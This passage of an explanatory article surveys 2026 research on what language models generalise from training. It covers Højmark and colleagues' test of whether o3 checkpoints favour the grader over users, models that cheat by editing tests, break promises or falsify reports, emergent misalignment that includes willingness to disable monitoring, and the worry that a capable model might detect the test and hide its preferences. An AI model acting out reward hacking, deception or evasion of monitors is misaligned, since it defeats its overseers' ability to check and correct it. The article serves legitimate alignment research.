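To check whether the test works, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test identified the right target for all three. But on three other sets of programming tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average.

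Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the fine-tuning had moved it towards users without reversing the preference. Their explanation is plausible, but it suggests the test is more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for finding out whom a single model favours. Small differences in how convincing the documents are could skew a single result, but they should affect both versions in a comparison similarly.

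A second check used models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. For comprehensions, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the difference rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

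### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They used three style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Four parties form six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuned copies. Each copy worked through 14 sets of programming tasks.

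Averaged over all the tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing or recalling documents, every gap should have widened.

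Another experiment replaced programming style with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leadership that insists on honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
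|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high in the left column as in the right for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so most of that checkpoint's change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, showed a similar pattern.

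These tests distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that follows another named party, but they do not isolate an inductive bias. If graders in the o3 run sometimes rewarded cheating, the training data favoured following the grader, so any learner might have picked up that rule. The rise also comes from a single training run, and models trained in runs of the same design can learn different rules.

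The course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) made a first attempt to reproduce the rise in another model and did not find it. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may have learned less reward-seeking from its training, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that either could explain a null result on a new model, and they had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results.

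### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the trait does nothing to earn the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and 60% of those are correct compared with 50% of the others. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share that mention the grader rises from 50% to about 55%. The Price equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology, gives this increase as

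change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

plus a second term for changes in the trait that do not come from selection. In the example, the covariance is 0.025 and the average reward is 0.55, so the increase is 0.045.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on features of a model's internal activity during training on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it rose or fell, although the size of the change varied between features. Two traits that always occur together in rewarded answers have the same covariance with reward, so selection alone cannot show which one the developer intended.

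Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a related framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. One such pressure may come from varied training. *Physics of RL*, an essay that works through a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. To see why it might, suppose a run contains 10,000 rewarded attempts, spread evenly over ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn at most 1,000 rewards. If the attempts are spread over 1,000 environments instead, the trick can earn at most ten. A strategy that works everywhere can earn all 10,000 in either case.

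In the essay's model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough. Variety adds evidence against narrow habits, and enough of that evidence can outweigh low prior odds.

The argument explains why a general strategy might beat many local ones, but not why that strategy would be reward-seeking rather than helpfulness. Doing what the user wants also works across environments if the graders are accurate. Variety would favour reward-seeking over helpfulness only if graders make mistakes that a reward-seeker can exploit, or if reward-seeking is easier to learn. Testing this would require training two groups of models on equally varied tasks, one with accurate graders and the other with flawed graders, then giving both groups the contrasting documents.

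### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could also give harmful answers on unrelated topics, which they called emergent misalignment. The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and broad ones such as "cause harm". Questions unrelated to code can distinguish between these rules, because the narrow rule predicts no change in those answers.

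Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, got a similar effect by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art. The model's average score rose from 0.03 to 0.49 across four measures: false answers on a truthfulness test, harmful answers to eight open-ended questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague. If the model had learned only a narrow rule about taste in art, this average would not have risen.

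It is harder to say which broad rule the model learned. Tagade and colleagues argue that such training disrupts the model's usual character instead of giving it a coherent evil one. After fine-tuning on various harmful or odd datasets, most of their models gave varied and often false answers to the question "Who are you?" Most also became little better than chance at telling their own summaries from another model's. This is some evidence for disruption, but a coherent evil character might also lie about its identity. The effect was also easy to undo, as further training on ordinary medical, financial or general-knowledge answers brought the GPT-4.1 average down to between 0.05 and 0.08.

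Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared two other explanations. If wrong content spreads, training on incorrect advice should produce broad misbehaviour, but if models learn a character, training on malicious answers should have a larger effect. They generated malicious answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance, and used an existing set of incorrect advice for comparison. Two open models became much more malicious after training on the malicious answers but scored near zero for malice after training on the incorrect advice. The incorrect advice also lowered their general knowledge scores, while the malicious answers did not.

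The comparison shows that a character can spread without a general loss of ability. It is less informative about what models learn from ambiguous data, because answers written by a deliberately evil character are direct evidence for that character. The near-zero scores also depend on a strict definition, which counted a response only if it showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or clearly unethical acts, so a model that had become generally careless could still have scored near zero.

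### Economics lessons that shift other opinions

The training data does not have to be harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on dry, academic, right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions. They fine-tuned other versions on left-leaning or balanced answers to the same questions. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The right-leaning answers fit both "favour free markets in economics" and "take the right-wing side on everything".

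Questions about other topics can distinguish between these rules. Graham and colleagues used a language model to rate answers from before and after fine-tuning on a political scale. Right-leaning training moved answers rightward in most categories, including ones as remote as holiday planning, and left-leaning training moved them leftward. These opposite shifts are strong evidence against the narrow rule because the two datasets used the same questions and differed mainly in their slant. A general effect of fine-tuning should have moved both models in the same direction.

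A separate test scored how extreme the models' answers were, from 0 to 1, on 85 prompts that probed for hard-right views and 85 that probed for hard-left ones.

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| After right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| After left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

A purely right-wing shift should raise only the first score, but right-leaning training raised both by about 0.2. These models may also have learned a third rule, such as "argue firmly for whatever position the wording suggests". The extreme answers are therefore weaker evidence of a right-wing ideology than the shifts in opposite directions.

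The style of training data may matter as well as its content. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 pushed back less against dangerous delusions, and its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on false answers lowered the score to 0.10.

Putting five of the training examples in a prompt moved the original model in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but less far. The model therefore probably linked opinions on economics to other opinions before fine-tuning. The broad shift would then come partly from the pretraining text, in which the same writers often express opinions on different subjects.

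### Good answers in the wrong place

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on good advice. One dataset recommended keeping and sharing research data so that others could check the results. This advice fits both "keep research data" and "keep any data", and they tested the models on cases such as the personal data of a mobile app's users. Another dataset covered choosing animals by sex in farming, and its test was about equal treatment of men and women. A third described dangerous acts in settings such as wildlife documentaries, and its test was about human safety.

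The table gives the percentage of test answers that a language model judged to be misaligned, before and after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6, 34.4 | 1.6, 29.2 | 3.0, 43.6 | 3.4, 51.1 |
| Privacy | 1.0, 11.9 | 0.2, 15.3 | 2.4, 31.2 | 2.2, 28.2 |
| Physical safety | 6.9, 18.3 | 6.3, 17.0 | 25.8, 31.4 | 20.9, 27.2 |

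Each dataset mainly affected its matching test, and scores on general alignment tests hardly changed, so a general loss of safety training does not explain the results. The bottom row understates the effect for the Llama models. Training Llama-3-8B on either of the other two datasets lowered its misalignment on physical safety to between 10.4% and 11.7%, while training it on the documentary examples led to more than twice that rate.

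The models might have been responding to shared words instead of having learned to recommend keeping data in general. To test this, Bakman and colleagues had a language model reword the privacy questions. One version left out the 20 input words that most strongly triggered the learned answers. Misalignment fell on this version but stayed well above its original level. When the rewording kept those words, the misalignment rate was generally closer to the rate on the original questions. Surface cues therefore contributed to the effect but did not fully explain it.

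The rewording left another cue in place. A language model had written the training examples and test questions to a common plan, and the two kinds of question had similar internal representations even before fine-tuning. The rates show that good advice can spread to the wrong context, but they probably overstate how often this would happen with questions not designed to resemble the training data. But Bakman and colleagues also found the effect with Dolly, an existing collection of instructions and answers.

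Adding up to 4,000 examples of general safety training did not reliably help with privacy, perhaps because the examples were not about when to keep data. Adding good answers on the same subject as the test greatly reduced the misalignment. The explanation in terms of odds predicts this, since only those answers distinguish "keep research data" from "keep any data".

### Why goals are harder to test than grammar

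When a network is trained on a synthetic grammar, a researcher can inspect every sentence it learned from. People outside the company that trained a large model usually can't inspect its pretraining text, which may describe AI systems that seek reward or people who hold right-wing views on both economics and crime. Comparing checkpoints from one run keeps the pretraining fixed, so it can show what later training changed, but not why the model was prone to change in that direction. Published models also often come without the checkpoints needed for this comparison.

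A program can't apply a goal such as "do what the developer wants" the way it can apply a grammatical rule such as "move the first auxiliary" to any sentence. Højmark and colleagues name a few parties and measure their relative influence, which leaves out others that might matter more, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases its grader to avoid modification, though the two might act very differently once nobody is grading them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally, so a test that rules out one of them leaves the others possible.

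Teaching a model a belief can change more than that belief. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's internal activity, which simple tools can detect. In Højmark and colleagues' honesty experiment, both sets of documents had the side effect of making the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before. They suspect that training on so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent.

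Comparing two opposite sets of documents cancels side effects that both sets produce, but not those that only one produces. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models' responses to a broad range of unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning, which would help to find such effects. Some models also failed to apply the new information to their tasks even though they could recall it when asked, so a small gap may mean that a model did not recall the information during the task.

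The model may also recognise the test. In selected transcripts, Højmark and colleagues show models choosing the users' preference because they expected graders to reward that choice. An item meant to set users against the grader then no longer distinguishes a helpful model from a reward-seeker, since both would side with the users. Teaching the preferences through fine-tuning instead of stating them in the prompt makes the test less obvious. Højmark and colleagues are unsure how long this will work, because a more capable model might notice that someone has altered its beliefs and hide the preference the test is meant to reveal.
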